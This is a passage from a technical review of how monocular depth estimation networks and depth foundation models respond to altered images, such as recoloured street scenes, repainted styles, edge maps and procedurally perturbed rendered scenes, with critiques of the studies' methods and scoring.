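| Pencil sketch | Mostly removed | Removed, along with colour |
| Style transfer | Disrupted by a pattern unrelated to depth | Replaced |
| Shuffled patches | Kept only within each patch | Kept |
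| Edge map | Partly kept, as finer or coarser lines | Removed |

### Recoloured street scenes

Van Dijk and de Croon tested MonoDepth on four altered versions of KITTI images. The first was greyscale. In the second, a false-colour version, each pixel kept its brightness but took its hue and saturation from KITTI's label images, which give every class of object an arbitrary flat colour. The third was the label images themselves. The fourth filled each object with the average colour of its class.

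| Images | Absolute relative error | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.124 | 84.1% |
| Greyscale | 0.130 | 83.1% |
| False colours | 0.128 | 81.6% |
| Flat unrealistic colours | 0.192 | 71.4% |
| Flat class-average colours | 0.244 | 69.1% |

The error rose by 5% or less when the images kept their brightness pattern, even if trees and cars had unrealistic colours. In the two flat versions, it rose by 55% for the label images and 97% for the class-average images. If MonoDepth relied on hue, the class-average images should have been easier, because their colours were realistic. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest that contrast matters instead, both between neighbouring regions and between light and dark areas within an object. Averaging tends to produce similar muted tones, which would leave little contrast between a car and the road.

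Godard and colleagues randomly shifted the colours of MonoDepth's training images, which may explain part of the network's tolerance of colour changes. The small differences between the first three rows also deserve little weight, because Van Dijk and de Croon copied the unmodified score from Godard and colleagues' paper, and greyscale did more harm on one measure while false colours did more on the other.

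Flat colours remove shading, lane markings and the shadow under each car as well as texture, because the labels count shaded tarmac as road. MonoDepth needed a dark lower edge to detect the fridge and the dog, so the missing shadows could explain some of the increase in error. Painting the shadows back into the flat images would show how much.

### Watercolours, sketches and borrowed styles

*A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures* (Bae, Hwang and Im, 2023) compared eight convolutional depth networks with eight that contain transformer layers, all trained on KITTI. It extends *Deep Digging into the Generalization of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Bae, Moon and Im, 2023), which compared five networks in the same way.

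Both papers start from a finding about image classifiers. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in clock faces. Convolutional classifiers tended to name the texture, while people named the shape. Bae and colleagues suspected that convolutional depth networks would also rely on texture, while transformer-based ones would rely on shape.

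The experiment used three altered copies of the 697 KITTI test images. Standard image-editing functions turned one copy into watercolours, which lose fine detail but keep their colours, and another into pencil sketches, which lose both fine detail and colour. A style-transfer program made the third copy by repainting each photograph with the textures of another picture.

The table gives absolute relative errors. Networks whose names begin with "MF" combine the decoder and training procedure of MonoFormer, Bae and colleagues' own network, with a different encoder.

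| Network | Encoder | Trained on | KITTI | Watercolour | Pencil sketch | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Convolutional | Video | 0.115 | 0.170 | 0.196 | 0.247 |
| PackNet-SfM | Convolutional | Video | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.204 | 0.205 |
| R-MSFM6 | Convolutional | Video | 0.112 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.294 |
| DIFFNet | Convolutional | Video | – | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.225 |
| MF-ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Video | 0.111 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.219 |
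| MF-SLaK | Convolutional | Video | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.268 | 0.224 |
| BTS | Convolutional | Measured depth | 0.061 | 0.225 | 0.247 | 0.284 |
| AdaBins | Convolutional | Measured depth | 0.058 | 0.301 | 0.165 | 0.317 |
| MonoViT | Transformer | Video | – | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.169 |
| MF-ViT | Transformer | Video | 0.118 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.186 |
| MF-RegionViT | Transformer | Video | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.260 | 0.242 |
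| MF-Twins | Transformer | Video | 0.125 | 0.166 | 0.205 | 0.232 |
| MonoFormer | Both | Video | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.175 |
| TransDepth | Both | Measured depth | 0.064 | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.146 |
| DepthFormer | Both | Measured depth | 0.052 | 0.135 | 0.162 | 0.274 |
| GLPDepth | Transformer | Measured depth | 0.059 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.099 |

The convolutional networks had average errors of 0.194 on watercolours, 0.204 on sketches and 0.252 on borrowed styles. The networks with transformer layers averaged 0.140, 0.167 and 0.190. Bae and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture and transformers more on shape, and that relying on texture makes a network generalise worse.

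GLPDepth's scores may contain a mistake. Its results for sketches and for images in borrowed styles are identical on every measure except absolute relative error, which is unlikely for such different images. Even without GLPDepth, the transformer group has the lower average on all three sets.

Individual networks often don't follow the pattern. DIFFNet, which is convolutional, handled sketches better than three of the transformer networks trained on video. On images repainted in borrowed styles, DepthFormer's error was about five times its KITTI error, and the increase for AdaBins was similar, while Monodepth2's error roughly doubled.

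In the test with clock-covered aeroplanes, texture and shape suggested different answers, so a classifier's choice showed which one it followed. But a borrowed painting style doesn't suggest any particular distance for a car. A larger error shows that repainting made the network's estimates worse, but not that the network used texture to estimate distance.

Style transfer isolates texture poorly, even in tests of classifiers. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the transferred texture brings colours and fragments of contour with it, and covers the background as well as the object. In a street scene, such fragments could hide the real edge between a tyre and the road. People also struggle to identify the textures in the original test pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports an agreement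 score of 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

### Comparing features before and after repainting

To see whether repainting changed what happened inside the networks, Bae and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of features:

1. Pass the original images through the encoder and record the features of its last layer. Do the same with the repainted images.
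2. For the originals, make a table K with one entry for every pair of images. The entry is the product of the two images' features, so it is large when the encoder represents them similarly. Make a table L for the repainted images in the same way.
3. Shift the entries of each table so that every row and column averages zero.
4. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the products. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is called HSIC(K, L).
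5. Divide by the corresponding sums for each table with itself:

CKA = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

CKA is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if their patterns are unrelated. For example, suppose an encoder represents two photographs of motorways similarly and a photograph of a narrow street differently. CKA is high if the encoder groups the watercolours of those scenes in the same way.

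Repainting the images changed the features of MonoFormer, MonoViT and GLPDepth least, and changed those of most convolutional networks more. ConvNeXt is convolutional, but its features changed about as little as those of the transformers. RegionViT is a transformer, but its features changed more than those of the other transformers.

A high CKA means that repainting did not greatly rearrange the features. This is not enough to show shape bias, because repainting preserves much besides the shapes of objects. An encoder that recorded only how much of each picture was road, buildings and sky could have a high CKA without representing the shape of any car. CKA is also unaffected by overall scale. If repainting only made every feature ten times weaker, CKA would be 1, even though the decoder might produce a very different depth map.

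The earlier paper used a simpler measure, the sum of feature correlations over 697 image pairs. MonoFormer's pure transformer version scored 697 for shape, compared with 273 for Monodepth2. If the score is the plain sum that Bae and colleagues describe, 697 is the maximum and means a perfect correlation for every pair. But the same network's error rose from 0.118 on ordinary images to 0.152 on watercolours and 0.378 on that paper's version of the borrowed styles. Its shape score is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it estimates depth when images are repainted.

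### Other places and bad weather

Bae and colleagues also tested the KITTI-trained networks on five other depth datasets, and on driving scenes in fog, in rain and at night. The table shows absolute relative errors for nine of the networks. Of the five other datasets, it includes only SUN3D, a collection of indoor scenes.

| Network | Encoder | SUN3D, indoors | Fog | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
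| Monodepth2 | Convolutional | 0.554 | 0.438 | 1.215 | 1.039 |
| MF-ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 0.254 | 0.353 | 0.658 | 0.714 |
| MF-SLaK | Convolutional | 0.379 | 0.839 | 0.856 | 0.916 |
| BTS | Convolutional | 0.403 | 1.092 | 1.366 | 0.707 |
| MF-ViT | Transformer | 0.244 | 0.368 | 0.803 | 0.935 |
| MF-RegionViT | Transformer | 0.358 | 0.643 | 0.798 | 1.067 |
| MF-Twins | Transformer | 0.256 | 0.350 | 0.795 | 0.831 |
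| MonoFormer | Both | 0.232 | 0.316 | 0.788 | 0.869 |
| GLPDepth | Transformer | 0.273 | 0.594 | 1.030 | 0.538 |

Networks with transformer layers usually did better, though MF-ConvNeXt had the lowest error of the sixteen in rain. An error near 1 means the estimates are off by about as much as the distances themselves, so none of these networks would be much use in the rain or at night.

These tests change the camera as well as surface appearance. Someone walking through a room holds the camera at a different height and angle from KITTI's, which could mislead a network that relies on vertical position. The fog and rain scenes come from Cityscapes, whose camera also differs from KITTI's. Since the fog and rain were added by computer to clear photographs, testing the networks on the originals would have separated the effect of the weather from that of the camera.

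### Architecture, pretraining and size

Bae and colleagues attribute the differences to how the encoders process an image. They think that convolution encourages reliance on local texture because each filter sees a small neighbourhood, and that self-attention in transformers encourages reliance on shape because it links distant parts of the image. They conclude from ConvNeXt and RegionViT that neither tendency is inherent to the whole family. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers, and RegionViT is a transformer that puts more emphasis on local regions.

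The "MF" networks allow the fairest comparison because they share a decoder and a training procedure and were all pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The three pure transformers in this group had average errors of 0.166 on watercolours, 0.213 on sketches and 0.220 on borrowed styles, while the two convolutional encoders averaged 0.165, 0.222 and 0.222. The large gap between transformers and convolutional networks almost disappears here, although five networks are too few to show that architecture has no effect.

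SLaK's result also fits poorly with the explanation based on locality. Its filters measure up to 51 by 51 cells, so each can cover a large part of the image. If a narrow view caused the sensitivity to texture, SLaK should have performed well on pencil sketches, but it had the highest error of the sixteen networks.

The networks also varied in size. In the earlier paper by Bae and colleagues, R-MSFM6 had 3.8 million parameters and Monodepth2 had 14.8 million, while the transformer version of MonoFormer had 138 million. The convolutional network closest to it in size was PackNet-SfM, with 128 million. The transformer had lower errors than PackNet-SfM on watercolours (0.152 against 0.174) and sketches (0.174 against 0.204), but the two were almost equal on the paper's borrowed styles (0.378 against 0.379). The paper also compares versions with convolutional (ResNet) encoders and versions with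 transformer encoders, but only on ordinary KITTI images, where the larger ResNet had an error of 0.113 and the larger transformer 0.116.

Training alone can change how much a classifier depends on a feature. Burgert and colleagues cut images into a six-by-six grid of patches and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of object parts but keeps the texture. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28% of its original accuracy. The same architecture with modern training kept 62%, about as much as a standard vision transformer (64%). When they smoothed away texture instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80%. They conclude that convolutional classifiers depend mainly on local shape, which casts doubt on the finding that inspired the depth studies.

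Pretraining matters for depth as well. *Depth Anything V2* (2024) compares large transformer encoders of similar size after training on the same computer-generated images. On KITTI, which was not in their training data, the absolute relative error ranged from 0.078 with a variant of DINOv2 to 0.278 with SynCLR, another pretrained encoder. An architecture that can generalise well evidently doesn't always do so. Convolutional encoders can also perform poorly after extensive pretraining. *MiDaS v3.1* (2023) reports leaving out ConvNeXt because its depth maps were not good enough, though the developers also rejected several transformers.

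Depth foundation models cope much better with pictures that are not photographs. On a test that asks which of two points is closer, the small version of Depth Anything V2 was right for 98.4% of pairs in paintings, cartoons and other unreal images, and for 95.7% in fog, darkness and similar conditions. The same small transformer scored 90.8% and 90.6% when trained only on computer-generated images with exact depth. Adding millions of varied real photographs to the training raised the scores. However, the test is fairly easy because the points in most pairs are at very different depths. A model can also order two points correctly while making large errors in their distances. *Distill Any Depth* (2025) shows plausible depth maps for sketches and line drawings but gives no error figures for them.

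### Networks trained on one kind of input

Wu, Heng and colleagues (2023), in *Depth Insight*, asked how well a network can learn depth when it never sees an ordinary photograph. They trained a separate copy of one convolutional network, with a ResNet-50 encoder, on each of several versions of NYU Depth v2:

- Edge maps: white lines on black, which Wu and colleagues call shape.
- Shuffled patches: squares of 16 by 16 pixels in random order, which they call local texture.
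- Scrambled colour: a photograph is a sum of wave patterns, and phase scrambling shifts each wave by a random amount. The strength of every wave stays the same, but objects dissolve into coloured noise.
- Scrambled greyscale and scrambled saturation: the same treatment without colour, or with only the purity of each colour.

They rearranged the true depth maps in the same way as the images, so that the network could learn to match the two, and then put the predicted depth maps back in order.

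| Input | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 | Absolute relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Full colour | 98.1% | 0.041 |
| Edge maps | 96.5% | 0.056 |
| Shuffled patches | 50.0% | 0.319 |
| Scrambled colour | 43.5% | 0.475 |
| Scrambled saturation | 36.9% | 0.532 |
| Scrambled greyscale | 36.1% | 0.563 |

Edges alone therefore contain almost enough information to estimate depth in these rooms. This doesn't show which cues a network trained on photographs uses, because each copy of the network could use only the cues in the images it received.

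In *The Devil is in the Edges* (2024), researchers gave edge maps to a network trained on photographs. The boundaries in its depth maps became sharper, but the spatial structure and scale were wrong. The network could not properly use the information in the edge maps. This doesn't show that it ignores edges in photographs, because images made only of lines were unfamiliar to it.

Treating the edge maps as "shape" and the shuffled patches as "texture" also makes the comparison uneven. An edge map keeps each object's vertical position, apparent size, line of contact with the floor and overlaps with other objects, as well as the converging lines of the room. It also keeps some of the texture gradient, because the edges of floorboards and tiles get closer together with distance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their edge maps may contain texture. The shuffled patches lose nearly all of these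 cues. Shuffling the edge maps too would test edges against surface patterns more fairly.

Accuracy rose from 41.0% with patches 4 pixels wide to 74.2% at 64 pixels and 93.1% at 128. A patch of 128 pixels can contain most of a chair and the floor beneath it. The paper does not make clear whether each image's patches were shuffled into a different random order. If they were, the network reached 93.1% without knowing how high in the photograph each patch belonged, which would suggest that vertical position in the whole picture is not needed indoors when enough of the surroundings remain visible. If the order was fixed, the network could have learned which places in the shuffled picture came from the bottom of the photograph.

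The high scores may also be inflated, because Wu and colleagues set aside their own 10% of the data for testing instead of using the standard test images. On the standard test, AdaBins, a more specialised network, reaches 90.3%, and only the large version of Depth Anything V2, after further training on NYU Depth v2, reaches 98.4%. NYU Depth v2 consists of video, so a random split would put neighbouring frames of the same room in both the training and test sets. A network could then partly recognise the room from its edges instead of working out its depth.

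The low scores are hard to interpret too, because Wu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a network that always predicts the average depth. Without that baseline, it is unclear how much of the 50.0% or 43.5% comes from texture or colour. Accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher with scrambled colour images than with scrambled greyscale ones, which suggests that colour contributes modestly.

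### Finding surfaces and judging their distance

Wu and colleagues' network hardly needed surface appearance, while most of Bae and colleagues' networks did badly when it changed. These results are compatible because the networks learned from different inputs. A network trained on edge maps has to find floors and furniture from lines, whereas one trained on KITTI can find roads and cars from familiar patterns of light and dark. Nothing in the KITTI network's training forces it to also learn a method that works without those patterns. MonoDepth's results fit this account, since changing the hue left the patterns in place and flat colours removed them.

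On this reading, surface appearance helps a network find the road and the objects on it, and other cues then determine their distance. The depth maps are consistent with this. Bae and colleagues report that convolutional networks lost the boundaries of objects in repainted scenes and sometimes produced unrecognisable maps, which looks more like a failure to find objects than a consistent error in their distances. This is still an inference, because none of the three studies measured detection and distance separately.

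A network can have a shape bias, in Bae and colleagues' sense, and still rely on vertical position. Repainting a street scene does not move or resize its cars, so a network that estimates depth equally well on watercolour versions could be using either position or size. One could find out which by pasting shrunken and raised cars into the repainted scenes.

None of the three studies changed only the texture gradient, for example by making the paving stones at the far end of a street as coarse as those nearby. Such edits are difficult in photographs but easy in computer-generated scenes, where researchers have already swapped objects' materials to test current networks.

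## Rendered scenes changed one factor at a time: tests of depth foundation models

A rendering program can turn a wooden chair into a metal one without changing its shape, its place in the room or the light falling on it. It also gives the exact depth of every pixel, which isn't available for a car pasted into a photograph. Nugent, Wu and colleagues at Princeton University used such a program to build PDE (Procedural Depth Evaluation), the benchmark described in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*. They tested nine networks: MiDaS, both versions of Depth Anything, ZoeDepth, UniDepthV2, Metric3D V2, Marigold, Depth Pro and MoGe.

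### Twelve kinds of change

The program, Infinigen, generates scenes from randomised code, and none of the nine networks had trained on its images. PDE has 38 scenes, each built around a chair, a desk, a cabinet, a fish or a cactus. The researchers made 12 kinds of change with up to 60 settings each, which gave 13,693 variations:

- Zoom with camera movement: the camera moves closer or farther away while its focal length changes, so the object stays about the same size in the picture.
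- Roll: the camera turns sideways around its line of sight.
- Pan or tilt: the camera turns left, right, up or down on the spot.
- Materials: either the object or everything in the scene gets a new surface, sometimes an absurd one such as a chair made of floor tiles. These count as two kinds of change.
- Lighting: lamps appear, disappear or change in strength, colour or type.
- Object rotation, object movement and object deformation: three separate changes. Deformations range from an open cabinet door to a twisted cabinet.
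- Occlusion: a cage of bars hides 10% to 40% of the object.
- Resizing: the object grows, and the camera moves so that the object still covers exactly the same pixels.
- Unusual background: a chair stands underwater, for example.

Some of these changes alter more than one factor. The zoom, for example, changes the lens, the camera's position and the visible background together. Changes to material and lighting are the easiest to interpret because they leave all true depths unchanged.

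### Error, instability and self-consistency

Nugent and colleagues compute three measures from the original picture and its N altered versions. Here Δ is the difference between two depth maps, for example the absolute relative error. The network's depth map of picture i is x_i, the true depth map is t_i, and picture 0 is the original.

- Average error: μ = the mean of Δ(x_i, t_i) over all N + 1 pictures.
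- Instability of accuracy: σ = Σ(Δ(x_i, t_i) − μ)²/N, which measures how much the error varies from picture to picture.
- Self-inconsistency: κ = the mean of Δ(x_i, x_0)² over the altered pictures, which compares the network's output with its own output for the original.

If a network places the back of a wooden chair 3 cm too near and the back of the same chair in metal 3 cm too far, its accuracy is perfectly stable because both errors are the same size, but it is not self-consistent. The researchers computed self-consistency only for changes that leave the object's depth map the same apart from rotation or scale. They did so for only five networks, because the output of the other four contains an unknown shift.

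The tables give relative errors without a unit, but these must be percentages. Depth Pro's average error is listed as 1.24, which can hardly mean 124% when 88.6% of its pixels were within 2.8% of the true depth. Instability is defined as a variance, but a second set of tables gives it in centimetres instead of square centimetres, so the published values are probably standard deviations. The self-inconsistency values also agree across the error measures only if they are not squared.

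The table below shows averages over the nine networks, except for self-inconsistency, which is averaged over five. It leaves out unusual backgrounds, which the researchers examined separately. Lower values are better throughout.

| Change | Average error (%) | Instability (percentage points) | Instability (cm) | Self-inconsistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom with camera movement | 1.94 | 0.55 | 1.41 | – |
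| Camera roll | 2.06 | 0.42 | 2.55 | 2.42 |
| Object deformed | 1.68 | 0.40 | 3.14 | – |
| New materials, whole scene | 1.71 | 0.37 | 2.09 | 2.04 |
| Camera pan or tilt | 1.72 | 0.35 | 2.30 | – |
| Occlusion | 1.97 | 0.35 | 2.21 | – |
| New material, object only | 1.77 | 0.31 | 1.73 | 1.88 |
| Object rotated | 1.74 | 0.31 | 2.06 | – |
| Object moved | 1.75 | 0.26 | 1.56 | – |
| Lighting | 1.72 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
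| Object resized | 1.72 | 0.18 | 2.03 | 1.12 |

The zoom has the highest instability in percentage points but the second lowest in centimetres, probably in large part because it changes the distance to the object. A 2 cm mistake in a chair's shape is 1% of the distance at 2 m but 0.5% at 4 m, so a network that made the same mistake in every picture would have an unstable relative error. Resizing shows the opposite pattern, because a larger object tends to produce larger errors in centimetres but similar ones in percent.

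Roll leaves the object's depth unchanged, so neither unit distorts the comparison, and it ranks second on both. It also has the highest self-inconsistency.

### Accurate networks and stable ones

Depth Pro had the lowest average error for every kind of change in the table, but roll affected it more than most. Its error was 1.10% in the lighting tests and 1.70% under roll, with an instability of 0.50. UniDepthV2's error rose from 1.35% to 1.71%, with an instability of 0.32, so the two networks were about equally accurate on rolled pictures.

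Part of Depth Pro's advantage came from sharper outlines. Many networks blur the boundary between an object and its background, and this affects thin chair legs most. When Nugent and colleagues ignored pixels near the outline, the errors of MoGe and UniDepthV2 came close to Depth Pro's.

The averages don't show how odd the individual failures are. In a rolled picture of a fish, Depth Pro placed the middle of the body nearest to the camera, although the head was nearest. In this scene it was more accurate than UniDepthV2 at small angles but less accurate at large ones. After a change of focal length, Depth Pro warped the top of a desk, while MoGe did not. Depth Anything V2 got the shape of a chair right when the chair was behind a few bars, but behind a denser cage it made the seat almost vertical, as if the seat were not attached to the front legs.

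In another test, the researchers added a bump to a desk. Depth Pro reproduced the bump at slightly the wrong size, while UniDepthV2 output a mostly flat surface. This is one hand-made example, but it suggests that UniDepthV2 may be stable partly because it outputs the usual shape of a desk even when the picture shows something different.

Like the earlier roll tests on real images, these roll results fit the explanation that networks do worse on tilted images because they learn from mostly level photographs. The results don't show which cue is responsible, because rolling the camera both slopes the horizon and puts the object in an unfamiliar orientation, and either could distort the depth map. Loss of ground contact is unlikely to explain the fish result, since a swimming fish doesn't touch the ground.

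Plausible explanations of depth errors have often failed when tested. Ali and colleagues showed five people 300 regions with depth errors, without telling them what cause a program had assigned to each. The group's consensus matched the program's labels no more often than expected by chance.

### What the alignment removes

By default, Nugent and colleagues apply scale-and-shift alignment to the object alone before scoring it. For a network that outputs depth, they choose the numbers a and b that minimise

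Σ(a·d_i + b − t_i)²,

where the sum runs over the object's pixels, d_i is the predicted depth and t_i is the true depth. Networks that output disparity get the same treatment in disparity.

Consider a chair that extends from 2.0 to 2.5 m away. A network that places it between 4.0 and 4.5 m gets a perfect score, because the alignment subtracts 2 m. A network that squashes it to between 2.0 and 2.1 m also gets a perfect score, because multiplying by 5 and subtracting 8 restores the true values. The score measures errors in the object's shape that stretching and shifting can't fix. It doesn't measure whether the network put the chair at the right distance.

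Alignment also makes a small error weaker evidence that a network estimated depth well. If a chair 50 cm deep stands 3 m away, giving every pixel on it the same depth produces an error of only about 4%. A cabinet front seen head-on lies at a single depth, so a network could miss the cabinet and still score almost perfectly, because alignment can set *a* close to 0 and *b* to the true distance.

The researchers also scored five networks with a scale but no shift. Their average error rose from 1.64% to 3.31%. New materials throughout the scene now caused the most instability (1.77), followed by roll (1.64) and zoom (1.17), while resizing still caused the least (0.65). A scale alone can still move the whole object to the right distance, so this version doesn't test distance either.

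The good scores on resized objects therefore don't show that these networks use apparent size to judge distance. Resizing is also poorly suited to testing this, because the object's apparent size stays fixed. Suppose a chair on the floor doubles in size. For the chair to cover the same pixels, the camera must move twice as far away and rise to twice its height. Familiar size still gives the old distance, since the chair looks the same. The position formula also gives the old distance if the network uses the old camera height. Both estimates are half the true distance, and the only evidence against them is that the surroundings now look small beside the chair. After alignment, a network that made this mistake would score as well as one that avoided it.

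### A test that would separate size from position

Two simple changes to a rendered scene, along with a different way of scoring, could settle the question. The original scene would have a chair 1 m tall, 3 m from a level camera that is 1.5 m above the floor. One version would shrink the chair to half its size without moving the point where it touches the floor. The other would keep the chair at full size and suspend it half a metre above the floor.

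| Picture | True distance | Position formula | Size formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chair | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Half-size chair on the floor | 3 m | 3 m | 6 m |
| Full-size chair suspended in the air | 3 m | 4.5 m | 3 m |

The suspended chair is the most important case because the contact rule gives the wrong depth for it, though the rule gives the correct depth for the half-size chair. The suspended chair's shadow on the floor would reveal the gap beneath it, so the test should include versions with and without the shadow.

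To score a network, one would fit the scale and shift of its predictions using only the floor and walls, then read off the chair's distance. The test could also include relative-depth networks, because the fit would supply their unknown scale and shift.

No such test appears to exist for Depth Anything 3 or the newer versions of MoGe either. PDE's small object movements come closest, but when an object moves along the floor towards the camera, its contact point and apparent size change together.

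### Lighting, materials and unfamiliar places

Lighting had one of the smallest effects in PDE, although some of the lighting changes cast strong shadows. The 2019 experiments might suggest a larger effect, because MonoDepth missed a fridge on the road until van Dijk and de Croon darkened its lower edge. If the networks in PDE had often lost a chair from the depth map when the light changed, the error would have risen towards 4% and the instability would have been well above 0.18. The score gives less assurance that the networks kept flat cabinets in the depth map.

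Changing a room's lamps is also a milder change than removing the shadow where an object meets the floor, because the narrow gap under a cabinet stays dark under most lamps. A network that relied on a dark edge at the base of an object might therefore do well in these tests. Still, the result is some evidence that newer networks depend less on particular patterns of light than MonoDepth did.

Changing the materials had a larger effect. Nugent and colleagues conclude that many networks cope badly with new combinations of shape and surface, even though a person can still recognise a chair covered in floor tiles. Depth Anything V2 was among the most stable, with an instability of 0.24 when only the object's material changed and 0.29, the lowest of the nine networks, when every material changed. The researchers suggest that this may be due to its large collection of real photographs with machine-made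 depth labels. By comparison, repainting street scenes greatly increased the errors of most networks trained only on KITTI.

Varied training data could reasonably explain the improvement since 2019, but the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The first version of Depth Anything also learned from a huge collection of photographs, yet its instability was 0.32 when the object's material changed and 0.38 when the whole scene's materials changed. The newer networks also differ from MonoDepth in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

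To test unusual surroundings, the researchers moved chairs into unrelated scenes while keeping their pose relative to the camera. They compared Depth Pro, UniDepthV2 and MoGe on the ordinary and altered pictures and found all three fairly robust. Strange deformations raised the error proportionally more than strange backgrounds did, but the deformed objects were desks and cabinets rather than chairs, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable.

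The test with an underwater chair shows only that the networks could still recover much of the chair's shape. It would also be an informative test of distance, because the usual floor and horizon are missing while the chair looks exactly as before, but the alignment removes the distance information.

The researchers acknowledge that PDE covers few kinds of objects and no driving scenes. Rendered images also differ somewhat from photographs, which could cause some of the instability.

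### Right shape, wrong distance

Tests on photographs show how much error alignment can hide. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 networks that output depth in metres, including MoGe-2, MoGe-3, UniDepthV2 and the metric version of Depth Anything 3, on 4,406 photographs from seven datasets. They ran seven of the networks both with and without the camera's true focal length, for 18 evaluations in all. They counted an image as a failure if the predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth at fewer than half of its pixels.

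Failure rates ranged from 7.7% for MoGe-3 when given the focal length to 44.0% for Depth Pro without it. Jiang and colleagues then multiplied each depth map by the median ratio of true to predicted depth in that image. This fixed 98.3% of the failures. In 78.8% of them, at least 90% of the pixels in the corrected map were within the tolerance, so the network had predicted the layout of the scene correctly and was wrong only about its overall scale.

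Depth Pro, the most accurate of PDE's nine networks, had the highest failure rate here. Supplying the focal length reduced the rate only to 31.4%. After correction for scale, an average of 95.0% of its pixels were within the tolerance. A network can evidently estimate shape well and distance badly, so PDE's ranking is not a good guide for anyone who needs depth in metres.

One of the seven datasets, HAMMER, happens to contain a controlled experiment on familiar objects. A robot arm moved a camera along the same path twice, once past a table with objects on it and once past the empty table. Over 371 matched pairs, the average failure rate was 49% with the table empty and 30% with objects. The error in scale was lower with objects for 10 of the 11 networks.

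Adding objects moved the average depth estimate closer to the camera for every network, by about 11% to 19%. This reduced the error for the ten networks that had placed the scene too far away and increased it for MetricAnything-DepthMap, which had placed it too near. If the networks were using the familiar size of a mug or a bottle to judge the scale of the room, MetricAnything-DepthMap's estimates should have moved farther away. The improvement in the other ten is therefore less convincing as evidence for familiar size. Objects also add texture and edges to a bare table, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these from the effect of size.

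The objects changed the networks' depth predictions for the whole room, not just for the objects' own pixels. When Jiang and colleagues computed the scale from the shared background alone, it changed by almost the same amount.

Printed posters had the opposite effect on accuracy. In a set of handheld recordings, the camera filmed plain boards and boards covered in printed material from roughly 1 m and 2 m away. All 11 networks underestimated the distance in all four recordings with print, typically by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.3. On the plain boards, the networks erred in both directions. After correction for scale, the depth maps were almost equally accurate with and without print.

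A poster can be any size, so its lettering and pictures are an unreliable guide to scale, and a network that relied on them could make this kind of error. But the recordings with and without posters also differed in camera movement, and Jiang and colleagues claim only a correlation. They suggest filming the same board from the same viewpoint with and without the print.

Scale error depended far more on the content of the recording than on the choice of network. Across the eight recordings of boards, differences between recordings accounted for 84% of the variation in average scale error, and differences between networks accounted for 7%. Networks that handle the focal length differently mostly erred in the same direction, which suggests a shared cause, such as similar training data or pretrained encoders. Ten of the 11 networks use a DINOv2 or DINOv3 encoder.

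### Depth Anything 3, MoGe-2 and unusual cameras

Making networks larger has not by itself solved the problem of digital zoom. The largest network that Noor and Arifin tested, a version of Depth Anything 3 with 1.69 billion parameters, had an exponent α of 0.56, so a twofold zoom reduced its estimated distances by about a third. The same zoom reduced the distances estimated by the small metric version of Depth Anything V2 by nearly half.

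Another version, DA3-Metric-L, kept its estimates almost constant when it received the true focal length (α = −0.05). It produces metres by multiplying the focal length by a network output that doesn't take the camera into account. A threefold zoom triples the focal length, so the final distance stays the same only if the network's output falls to about a third. The multiplication corrects the network's error afterwards, so the constant estimates don't mean that the network interpreted the enlarged picture differently.

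This also limits what the zoom test in PDE can show about distance. The test changes the focal length and the camera's position together, and a network that got the focal length wrong could place the object at the wrong distance without affecting its aligned score. The score would include only the part of the error that warps the object's shape.

Among the tests of newer networks, drone footage differs most from ordinary photographs. *AerialMetric* (2026), a benchmark, reports that the accuracy of MoGe-2 and UniDepthV2 dropped steeply when the drone climbed from 80 to 120 m. It also reports severe failures when the camera pointed straight down and when it was tilted up to 45 degrees below the horizontal, with no steady trend between those angles.

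Further training on aerial images reduced MoGe-2's absolute relative error from 55.3% to 21.3% on drone videos from the internet, with distances up to 400 m. The share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth rose from 9.5% to 53.7%. The adapted network was also accurate at every height and camera angle tested in the benchmark's main data.

The improvement supports the idea that the original networks were trained on pictures taken near the ground. It is harder to determine whether those pictures lacked steep camera angles, such large distances or roofs seen from above, because a climbing drone also moves farther from everything below it, making every object look smaller. Rendering the same houses from a fixed distance at different camera angles would separate the effect of angle from that of distance, though the camera would still show more roof and less wall as it moved overhead.

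## Vision-language models when size or position misleads

In a vision-language model, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. A language model takes these tokens together with the question and generates the answer. The model doesn't produce a depth map, so researchers can't measure how far away it places an object. They usually ask which of two objects is closer and compare the share of correct answers with the 50% expected from guessing.

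Researchers have tested vision-language models in cases where position indicates the wrong object and in others where apparent size does. Depth foundation models have not yet been given this test.

### Two objects in a room

Zou and Marttinen tested eleven models from five families. Each of their rendered scenes shows two simple shapes in a room with a checkerboard floor, 2.5 to 7 m from the camera and at least 1 m apart in depth. They chose each object's depth, apparent size and height in the picture independently, then calculated how large the object had to be and where in the room it had to go. They made 500 scenes of each kind:

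- Consistent: the closer object looks larger and sits lower.
- Size conflict: the closer object looks smaller, and both sit at the same height in the picture.
- Vertical conflict: the closer object sits higher, and both look equally large.
- Decorrelated: the closer object is equally likely to look larger or smaller, and to sit higher or lower.

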